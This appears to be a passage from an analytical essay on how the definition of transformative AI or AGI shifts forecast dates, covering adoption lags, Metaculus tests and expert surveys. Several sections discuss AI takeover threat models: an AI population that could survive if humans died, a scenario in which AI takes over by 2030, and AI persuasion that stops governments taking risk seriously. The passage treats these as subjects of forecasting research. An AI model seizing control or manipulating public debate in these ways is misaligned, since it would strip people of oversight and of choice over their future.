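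In 2021, Karnofsky defined PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" progress across science and technology. This is close to the research condition in his 2016 definition, but that condition also required the resulting technology to drive a transition. An AI system qualifies as PASTA on ability alone, so the claim that a transition would follow is a prediction that may be wrong.

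The reader who thought computers might already count as transformative also disputed this prediction. PASTA has to speed up science, but the definition doesn't specify by how much. Science might also be automated so gradually that nobody notices a jump. Computers already do most of the calculations, simulations and illustrations that scientists once did by hand, and a scientist from the past might think we had automated the vast majority of the work. Going from 90% to 99% automation could likewise take years, with growth staying about the same as it is now.

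Karnofsky replied that there is some degree of automation at which science would move dramatically faster than it ever has. He didn't claim to have proved this. His main reason was a feedback loop, in which AI that does research helps produce better AI, which does more research. He also thought that past growth suggests how fast progress might become if the number of human minds no longer limited it. He added that some technologies could be transformative on their own.

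A calculation shows where the two views differ. Suppose a discovery takes 100 hours of research work, the number of scientists is fixed, and machines do their share instantly and for free. People spend 10 hours on each discovery at 90% automation and one hour at 99%, so discoveries come ten times as often. If the move from 90% to 99% takes thirty years, the rate of discovery rises by 8% a year. That change would be gradual, as the reader expected, but very noticeable over a career.

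The history of computing suggests that the real effect would be smaller. When machines took over calculation, scientists found new work that only people could do, such as writing software and interpreting far larger datasets. A machine can therefore do 99% of the tasks on an old list but far fewer of those on the current one. People will keep finding such work unless machines can do the new tasks too, as PASTA requires. The reader therefore seems right about the approach to PASTA, and Karnofsky has the better argument about what follows it, provided that experiments, clinical trials and factories don't become the new limit. But if the approach is gradual, two careful judges could easily disagree by a decade about when machines became able to do "essentially all" of the tasks.

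### AI that could survive without people

In the same 2026 post, Cotra proposed replacing AGI with a self-sufficient AI population, a milestone she considered more concrete. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they would need to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The AI systems would have to do an enormous range of physical work. At first, robots would maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. Later, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and find substitutes when materials ran short. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what people know now. Cost would hardly matter, since there would be no human workers left to undercut.

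Unlike HLMI, this milestone depends on what people have built. AI might be able to run every power station, but if human crews still run them and there are no robots to take over, the AI population may not survive without people. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because she expects chip-makers and AI companies to automate their own work as soon as they can, and anyone who expects otherwise really disagrees with her about the future. She also chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everybody before it could maintain itself would soon stop running. She allows that AI might seize control while still relying on people for physical work, so self-sufficiency could come too late to serve as a warning.

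Cotra acknowledges that there would probably be an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd jobs around the factories and nobody knows whether they are indispensable. Testing this directly would mean killing them, though a factory could get weaker evidence by sending its staff home for a month. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says she thinks this milestone is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree about humanoid robots and about tacit knowledge, the part of a trade that workers have never written down.

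### Which milestones include others

| Milestone | One system or many? | Does it have to be affordable? | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One | No | No |
| First general AI system | One | No | One model kit |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | One | Yes, at most five times the cost of labour | No |
| 99% of fully remote jobs | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Automated coder | One, presumably in many copies | Not in the short definition | No |
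| PASTA | Many allowed | No | As much as research needs |
| HLMI and FAOL | Many allowed | Yes, cheaper than workers | Yes |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Many allowed | No | Yes, with the robots already built |

One milestone is stricter than another if anything that meets the first must also meet the second. HLMI is stricter than PASTA, as Karnofsky noted, because "every task" presumably includes scientists' tasks. PASTA is stricter than the superhuman AI researcher, since AI research is part of science, and the superhuman AI researcher is stricter than the automated coder. HLMI also implies FAOL, which implies that 99% of remote jobs are automatable.

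Outside these two chains, meeting one definition usually doesn't imply meeting another. AI that could run every laboratory in the world but couldn't fix a leaking pipe would meet the definition of PASTA but not FAOL. Cheap robots that fix pipes, drive lorries, cook and clean, along with software that keeps the accounts, could do most of the world's jobs without ever having a new scientific idea. They would meet the jobs condition in Karnofsky's 2016 definition but not the definition of PASTA. Neither ability includes the other, so a forecaster who expects one first can't treat its date as a minimum or a maximum for the other.

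AI could also meet the definition based on remote work without meeting the one based on coding, or the reverse. The programmers at a few leading AI companies are a tiny share of remote workers, so they could all fall within the 1% that AI can't yet replace. An automated coder may be no good at selling insurance by video call. Other pairs of definitions differ on cost or on whether a single system must do all the work. A system that does office work at three times a worker's wage could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not HLMI. Ten thousand cheap machines that each did one job perfectly could meet the definition of HLMI, but none of them would be the institute's AGI.

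Karnofsky warned against relying on AI to master human work in a predictable order. Chess programs beat every human long before software could reliably tell a dog from a cat. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to research and write a good machine-learning paper in 19, a difference far too small to settle which will come first. Asked which occupation would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs. Two years later, the AI Futures Project put coding first in its sequence.

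Kokotajlo gave his own order in the comments on *AI Timelines*. He expected remote tasks to become automatable first, then AI to become able to overpower humanity, then all tasks to become automatable, and finally machines to actually do them all. He thought the first three might happen within a year, possibly within a month. If so, the forecast date would depend little on which of those abilities a forecaster chooses, but it would depend much more on that choice if robots or tacit knowledge take decades, as Lee thinks they might.

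### The Metaculus tests in 2026

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met three of the four tests for weakly general AI, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to pass all the tests. A newer model can very probably do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, but someone still has to demonstrate it. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions still gave a future date for the milestone.

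The tests have aged in different ways:

- **Winograd schemas:** Met, but no longer informative. Their designers wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by using statistics from large collections of text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that such statistics have worked far better than expected.
- **SAT mathematics:** Almost certainly met under the current wording. The original question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that few outsiders could check for a model trained on much of the internet. The wording in use in 2026 omits it.
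- **Loebner-style Turing test:** Disputed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called it the hardest of the four, since it alone has an opponent trying to make the machine fail. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a paper in March 2025 with the title *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Metaculus's administrators, however, have said that they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so a pass against casual judges might not be enough.
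- ***Montezuma's Revenge*:** The one test that Mollick considered unmet. It has also become odd. A language model has probably read descriptions of the game's rooms, and it's unclear whether using them counts as learning the game from the screen.

A developer could remove most of the doubt by training one model on all four tasks. A single network would arguably satisfy the requirement of unity, and a confident and credible statement from the developer counts as proof under the question's rules. But a company gains little by teaching its best model a video game from the 1980s, so the date the question resolves may depend more on who took an interest in it than on when AI became able to pass.

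The exam questions are the clearest success on the harder list. Leading models now average over 90%, and the test has also become easier to pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a March 2026 copy of the page, no longer includes the minimum of 75% in every subject. The set has 57 subjects, so if they count equally, a system could score zero in one and pass by averaging 92% in the rest. Forecasts from before and after the change are therefore about slightly different milestones.

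The programming test is harder to assess. A separate Metaculus question, opened in 2022, covers easier problems from the same benchmark, APPS. It was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026, perhaps because developers have moved on to newer benchmarks and no longer publish APPS scores. A model may well be good enough to pass the test even if there is no accepted result to prove it.

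The other two tests can't be settled by looking up a score. For the Turing test, someone has to recruit judges and human competitors for two-hour conversations, and Metaculus's administrators have to approve the design. The model car test requires a robot that can handle small parts. Because robotics has lagged far behind software, this is the test of the four most likely to be beyond current systems. This question was also still open in July 2026. If the model car test is keeping it open, its forecast date depends mainly on progress in robot dexterity, and AI could automate remote work or AI research years earlier.

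## Invention, adoption or effect: which moment counts

Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI requires AI that "precipitates" a transition, but it doesn't specify whether the date is that of the AI's invention, adoption or effect. Suppose a laboratory finishes an AI in 2032 that can do all of a scientist's work, half of the world's large firms use it by 2041, and world economic growth passes 15% in 2049. A forecaster who predicted transformative AI for 2032 and another who predicted it for 2049 could both claim to have been right.

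Forecasters could date the arrival of transformative AI to when somebody builds the first capable system, when people use it widely, when statisticians can measure its effect, or when nobody can prevent that effect. In the example, the last of these might come in 2036, if by then so many companies and governments had copies of the system that no authority could recall them all.

### What "precipitates" means

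The verb "precipitate" connects a cause with a later result, and the definition applies to the cause. Gavrilo Princip fired the shot that precipitated the First World War on 28 June 1914. The war began a month later, so nobody could have described the shot that way in June, but historians still date it to June. By the same reasoning, transformative AI arrives when the system does, even if people recognise it only decades later. This is the most natural reading of the definition, but a forecasting question that used it could not be resolved until long after the date it specified.

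It also leaves open which system's date to use. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the 2032 model would have been replaced long before 2049, and its successors would have brought about most of the transition. A judge would have to decide which model was the first that could have set off the transition.

Open Philanthropy used two different moments in the same note. One footnote restates the 2016 forecast as the chance that transformative AI "will be developed" by 2036, which suggests the date it is built. In another, Muehlhauser writes that the Industrial Revolution's impact was essentially guaranteed by 1810, which is the date an impact is "locked in". A system could exist in 2035 without its impact being locked in, because governments might still be able to ban it.

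In his Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, Tom Davidson avoided this ambiguity by defining AGI as AI that "could readily" perform roughly all cognitive tasks. Under this definition, the date of AGI depends on what AI could do, not on how many people use it.

### Steam and electricity

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley. It burned so much coal that it was most practical at collieries, where fuel was cheap. James Watt patented a design that used far less fuel in 1769, and his first commercial engines started work in 1776. In the 1780s he and his partner Matthew Boulton began selling engines that could turn a wheel and drive mill machinery. But steam overtook water power only after 1830, and Crafts estimates that its contribution to productivity growth peaked in 1850–1870.

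Electricity took less time. Edison's company opened generating stations in London and New York in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly over the next decade. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), partly to answer Robert Solow's complaint that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

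David's explanation was that owners had to redesign their factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes generally required a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still worked.

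| Moment | Steam in Britain | Electric motors in American factories |
|---|---|---|
| First capable system | 1712 (Newcomen) or 1776 (Watt) | 1880s |
| Wide use | After 1830 | Around 1920 |
| Measured effect | 1830–1870 | 1920s |
| Effect no longer preventable | Perhaps by 1810 | No agreed date |

The dates for steam span about 150 years, or almost a century if one starts with Watt. A prediction in 1700 that steam would transform Britain by 1780 would have been right about the engine but at least fifty years too early about its effect on the economy.

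Muehlhauser's date of 1810 is almost a century after Newcomen's engine and about fifty years before steam's contribution peaked. He gave no detailed argument for it, but it is plausible. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive in Wales in 1804, and Robert Fulton ran a steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. By 1810, suppressing steam would have required several governments to act together against an obviously useful machine. It is harder to say whether industrial growth would have continued, since growth depended on more than steam.

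Steam and electricity were slow to have large effects on the economy for different reasons. Electric motors worked well decades before factories got the full benefit, so most of that delay came from reorganising the factories. Steam engines were still becoming much cheaper to run in the mid-nineteenth century. If a "capable" engine means one cheap enough for most mills, it arrived long after Newcomen's, and the adoption lag (the time from when a technology exists to when it has large effects on the economy) was a few decades. Anyone who applies the steam precedent to AI therefore has to decide whether today's models are more like Newcomen's engine or the engines of 1850.

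### The case for a lag of decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which adoption grows). In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

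Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Learning that requires comparing people who have the product with people who don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts gradual effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, because most of what holds the effects back lies outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. The guide also finds that AI often speeds up a step that wasn't causing the delay, because earlier software had already made that step quick. In legal disputes, competition can cancel the rest of the gain, since a tool that helps both sides produce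 more work may not settle the dispute any sooner.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, Narayanan argues that another limit is how AI learns, because it will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations. Developers have to wait for those cases to occur, and customers may not want to bear the system's mistakes while it learns. The delay should be longest where errors do the most harm. For example, a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing has already spent the customer's money, while a bad paragraph in a research summary wastes a minute of the reader's time.

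Jobs also change while AI takes over parts of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when he said it, according to Ethan Zuckerman in the magazine *Prospect*. One hospital can't establish what will happen elsewhere, but it illustrates Hinton's mistake. He treated a forecast of what software would be able to do with an image as a forecast of employment.

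The longest delays in this argument come from assuming that each wave of AI progress must wait for people to deploy the last one, an assumption Steve Newman identifies in *Lab vs. Life*. Suppose AI needs five more rounds of improvement, each taking a year in the laboratory and six years of use in the world. If every round needs experience from using the previous one, the process takes 35 years. If the laboratory can complete all five rounds first, the process takes 11 years, with five years of research followed by six years of use.

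### The case for a shorter lag

Cotra expects AI companies to apply AI to their own research first, which they can do without persuading hospitals or regulators. They would train it on code, games, simulated workplaces and work inside the company. If the skills it learned there transferred well to messier tasks, the AI could enter the wider economy already competent. In Cotra's scenario, the transition takes a few years and happens mostly inside the companies, so outsiders see little of it until many changes appear at once.

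Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games or simulations to open-ended tasks would count against his view. He also said his views would change substantially if records from inside AI companies showed that AI was leading teams and moving significant amounts of money. An observer could look for both kinds of evidence well before economic growth changed.

AI that can run a firm might also shorten the lag by removing the need to convert existing firms. Electrification was slow partly because factory owners already had buildings and shafts that worked. Such an AI could start a new company with no old methods to give up, and could do much of the planning and software work that reorganisation requires. Older firms would then have to adopt AI or lose customers. Cotra thinks people might remain chief executives on paper but leave all the decisions to AI, because every competing company has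 done so.

Narayanan expects such a world too, but over decades. He also doubts that running a successful company is a fixed ability that an AI could have, because success means having an advantage over rivals, and the rivals can use the same AI. This is a good reason to doubt that any one AI-run firm would outcompete everybody, but a weaker reason to expect slow adoption, because rivals who all need AI to keep up will adopt it quickly. A new firm still needs customers, and in some trades it needs land and licences, so the argument for a short lag is much stronger for software than for hospitals or housing.

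Part of the disagreement is about which moment counts. Cotra remarked that she and Narayanan were almost asking different questions. Both could be right, because she wanted to know when the first explosive consequence might occur, while he was describing how long AI would take to replace the last job. That time depends on the most cautious users in the most regulated trades.

The lag may also differ between abilities. Suppose AI can do all bookkeeping by 2028, but firms take fifteen years to adopt it. AI that can run research projects and companies arrives in 2035 and takes only five years to adopt. The later AI then has its effects in 2040, three years before the earlier one. Kokotajlo describes an extreme version, in which research accelerates so much during a lag of several years that world growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he later published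 with colleagues, AGI arrives in 2027 and AI takes over by 2030, according to a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The three-year lag is an assumption, and there is no precedent for one that short across a whole economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI that improves its own design still can't remove external limits. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way. Their reply is persuasive about drug trials and power stations, but less so about office routines, which firms keep partly because redesigning them takes skilled work that a capable AI could do.

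### Adoption and productivity in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this comparison misleading because a social network is of little use until people's friends have joined, and Netflix began with few programmes and charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, and that two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

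The number of users also doesn't show how little some of them use AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI, at work or privately. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only a quarter, or roughly 15% of everyone surveyed, used it every day. In surveys of use at work, Hartley and colleagues found a decrease, while Gallup and a team led by Alexander Bick found a continuing rise towards 50%.

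The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks, and in autumn 2025 about 10% said yes. Late that year it began asking about AI in *any* business function, including marketing and accounts, and the share rose to about 17%. Most of that increase comes from the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates the growth in adoption. The change could also have caused a forecasting question based on this survey to resolve early.

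People with access to the most capable models don't always use them. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The low figure supports their distinction between access and use, but the sharp rise suggests that a design change can end some delays in adoption almost immediately.

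In software, writing code is only part of producing something people use. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. But Google had released neither the code nor the prompt, which ran to thousands of lines, and simple operating systems are common student projects. The demonstration is evidence about what agents can write, but an operating system that people rely on also needs maintenance, security fixes and users willing to switch to it.

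National statistics showed no transition by the spring of 2026. In the same newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan reported the journalist Derek Thompson's assessment that GDP growth had so far been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson found this consistent with an ordinary general purpose technology, but it is equally consistent with Cotra's scenario, in which most effects come late. Average growth in 2026 is strong evidence against forecasts of a transformed economy by then, but it doesn't help much to distinguish a lag of five years from one of thirty.

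Productivity figures may mislead at first. Firms that reorganise around a new technology spend time on retraining and new procedures, and national accounts do not count most of this as investment. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

A rise in productivity growth may not last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Afterwards, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to many further inventions and the microscope because it improved research. For several years, the statistics could look the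 same in all three cases. Baily and colleagues consider generative AI's future effect on productivity uncertain.

A short-term forecast can miss a technology's economic effect. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's economic impact, and that his estimate was far lower than most. A ten-year forecast for electric motors made in 1882 could have been accurate and still predicted almost no economic effect.

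### The last moment at which choices matter

Slow adoption by firms doesn't delay every consequence of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. Cotra similarly argues that regulation and customers' preferences won't hold back illegitimate uses the way they hold back helpful ones. Anyone trying to prevent a disaster therefore can't treat the date of wide use as a deadline.

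Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that someone trying to reduce the risks from AI should forecast the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to do so. People use timelines to plan careers, and a plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is useless if the outcome is settled in ten, even if AI takes another decade after that to gain control. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who also recommends focusing on the period when people can still act, which may end long before the catastrophe.

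His examples show how ordinary that day might look. In one, a dangerous AI is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rival developers who can't be convinced of the danger will soon have their own. In another, many weaker systems are already making money across the economy, and the profits create too much political opposition to slowing down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so partisan that no government will take the risk seriously.

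This date differs slightly from Muehlhauser's 1810. By 1810 it may have been impossible to prevent industrialisation, but people could still influence what it would be like. For example, Parliament restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833. If AI follows that pattern, the transition could become inevitable decades before people lose the ability to influence it. Kokotajlo fears that people could instead lose that ability before any economic transition has begun.

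Narayanan and Kapoor would probably put the point of no return much later, if they accepted the concept at all. They think benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which gives firms, governments and individuals many opportunities to intervene. If there is a long lag between development and deployment, choices would still matter for decades after the first capable system. The length of the lag therefore affects both when the economy will change and how urgent it is to act now.

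Of the four moments, the point of no return is the hardest to observe. A demonstration can show that a capable system exists, surveys can measure its use, and national accounts can eventually show its effect. But establishing that people can no longer change the outcome requires knowing what would have happened if they had tried. Even Howard's clairvoyant couldn't know that, because those attempts never take place.

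Kokotajlo allows that people might lose the ability gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. If the ability declined steadily to zero between 2030 and 2040, half would be gone by 2035 and nine-tenths by 2039, so the date would depend on what counts as "most". It would also depend on whose ability counts, since a head of government may still be able to act after independent researchers no longer can. In the persuasion example, the judges' own judgment might have suffered.

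Hindsight doesn't necessarily settle whether a loss of control came before growth picked up. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected to Kokotajlo's example of European conquest because growth was already picking up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, but thought most of his argument still held.

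## How far the forecast date moves with the definition

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every human task, and others when machines would be able to do every human occupation. The two milestones are nearly equivalent, but the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. If wording alone can move a date by 69 years, the difference between two published forecasts is, by itself, weak evidence of how much their definitions matter.

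### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It asked some of them, chosen at random, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the version about tasks, and others about full automation of labour (FAOL), the version about occupations. The two groups should hold the same beliefs about AI on average, so a large difference in their answers has to come from the questions.

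Each respondent gave three points on a probability distribution. In AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities framing, they gave the year by which they thought the milestone had a given chance, such as 50%, of being reached. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be reached by a given year. AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

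The survey has had four editions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers invited to the first edition replied. AI Impacts ran the latest edition in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio gives the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Asked in | Researchers in the sample | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
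|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(For 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave 2059 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues later gave 2060.)

Since HLMI implies FAOL, for any year t

P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t)

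and the median for FAOL can't be later than the median for HLMI. In all four editions it was later by more than half a century. No individual respondent broke the rule, because nobody answered both questions, and bad luck in the random assignment can't plausibly explain the same large gap four times. HLMI is, if anything, the slightly stricter milestone, so the difference in definition should push the dates the other way. The whole gap therefore has to come from how people read and answered the questions.

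One likely cause is that respondents thought about adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists misread the definition, researchers filling in a questionnaire probably did too. But this can't be the only cause. Electric motors took about forty years to spread through American factories, and an adoption delay that long would still leave 29 years of the 69-year gap in 2023 unexplained.

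The questions also came in a different order. Before giving a date for full automation, the FAOL group considered particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and then named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group had to imagine "every task" without any such examples. Thinking about hard cases first is likely to lead people to give a later date for all jobs. This may correct for overconfidence, or it may give the hardest case too much weight.

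The framing of the question can also move the forecast date, even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts noted that in the first edition, people consistently gave later forecasts when asked for the probability by a certain year (fixed years) than when asked for the year of a certain probability (fixed probabilities). This doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both groups contained both framings.

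Fitting the curves adds some uncertainty, particularly for late dates. AI Impacts used gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for waiting times. If a respondent gives a 10% chance within 20 years, one gamma curve through that point reaches 50% after 63 years and another after 132. The respondent's other two answers narrow the range of curves that fit, but if all three concern the next few decades, a median in the 22nd century is still an extrapolation. A gamma curve also rises towards 100%, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never arrive. In AI Impacts' reanalysis of the surveys, Tom Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on the analyst's judgment.

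Most people who quote the survey give only the HLMI date, and AI Impacts' headline figure in 2022 left out the answers about FAOL. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the HLMI group understood the future better. Someone who trusted both groups equally would average their curves. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047. The FAOL curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so in 2047 it was between 10% and 50%. The average for 2047 is therefore between 30% and 50%, which puts the combined median after 2047.

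### One forecaster, several milestones

The survey shows how the forecast date moves when the wording changes but the milestone stays nearly the same. Comparing the dates that individual forecasters have given for different milestones helps show how the date moves when the milestone itself changes.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also forecasts a "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs. He sees a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He reasons that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to used in most of them, and that AI has so far spread faster.

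Alexander's forecast moves at least a decade or so later when the milestone is AI's adoption instead of its ability. Adding his two medians gives 2044 for the later milestone, ten years after AGI. This figure is rough because the median of a sum needn't equal the sum of the medians. Both of his distributions have long tails on the late side, which usually makes the true median later. The threshold also drops from 90% of jobs in the first milestone to half in the second, so the gap would be longer if he had asked when AI would *do* 90% of the jobs.

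Metaculus has two questions that define general AI by different lists of abilities. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The four-year gap seems reasonable because the second list is harder and includes passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car. Some of the gap may also come from who answered each question, since the two groups of forecasters probably overlap a good deal but aren't identical.

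The AI Futures Project forecasts much shorter gaps between milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The second milestone covers every office job rather than one kind, yet these forecasters think it may follow the first within months.

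They expect this because the first milestone speeds up progress towards the second. How much it does so is a matter of judgment. In January 2026, for example, Eli Lifland forecast the automated coder about a year and a half later than his project's model did, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. But he forecast AI that outperforms top experts a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. His two milestones were therefore three years closer together than the model's, although the definitions were the same.

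### Why a higher threshold may cost months or decades

The AI Futures Project also published a simple calculation that shows what these gaps depend on. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated when an automated coder would arrive from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 once coding is fully automated. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19:

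time needed = 5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028.

The threshold of 20 is uncertain, and the project's full model uses 32. Raising it to 32 means that the quantity has to reach 31 instead of 19. In general, when something grows exponentially,

delay = doubling time × log₂(new threshold ÷ old threshold)

so the higher threshold costs 5 × log₂(31 ÷ 19), or about three and a half months. If uplift minus 1 doubled every five years instead, the same change of threshold would cost three and a half *years*.

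In this calculation, the forecast date depends more on the current uplift than on the threshold. Kokotajlo thought an uplift of 1.04 was something like a lower bound and 2 was likely, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date nearly a year later, and starting from 4 moves it about eight months earlier. People who agree on what an automated coder is can therefore give dates a year and a half apart if they disagree about how useful AI is today.

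The formula explains much of the pattern in published forecasts. The choice of definition matters most to someone who expects AI to improve slowly, because small differences in the threshold then move the date by decades. It matters little to someone who expects explosive progress, because every milestone comes at about the same time. The same applies to economic growth. If the world's growth rate doubled every two years once it began to rise, it would pass 30% two years after it passed 15%, but if it doubled every forty years, it would meet the stricter threshold forty years later.

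The formula applies only to two thresholds on the same exponential curve. A stricter definition may instead add a different kind of requirement, such as that AI can do plumbing as well as coding, or that a legal ban on AI doctors has ended. The extra time then depends on how long that requirement takes to meet.

### A delay of four years and medians twenty years apart

Forecasts of AGI and of very fast economic growth should be consistent with each other, since AGI is the usual explanation of how such growth could happen. On Metaculus they don't seem to be. Forecasters there have estimated that world growth of 25% a year would follow AGI by about four years, but the median dates for AGI and for growth on that scale are some twenty years apart. That gap is about sixteen years longer than the estimated delay, which might mean that one of the medians is wrong.

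That conclusion would be too quick, because the forecast of four years probably describes only the futures in which the growth happens. Suppose that AGI leads to 25% growth with probability q, always after exactly four years, and that otherwise such growth never comes. Then

P(growth by year t + 4) = q × P(AGI by year t)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032 and an 80% chance by 2048, and that q, the chance that fast growth follows AGI, is 62.5%, with a delay of four years. The chance of fast growth then reaches 50% in 2052, four years after the chance of AGI reaches 80%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The median date for fast growth is therefore twenty years later than the median date for AGI, even though growth never takes more than four years to follow AGI when it does follow.

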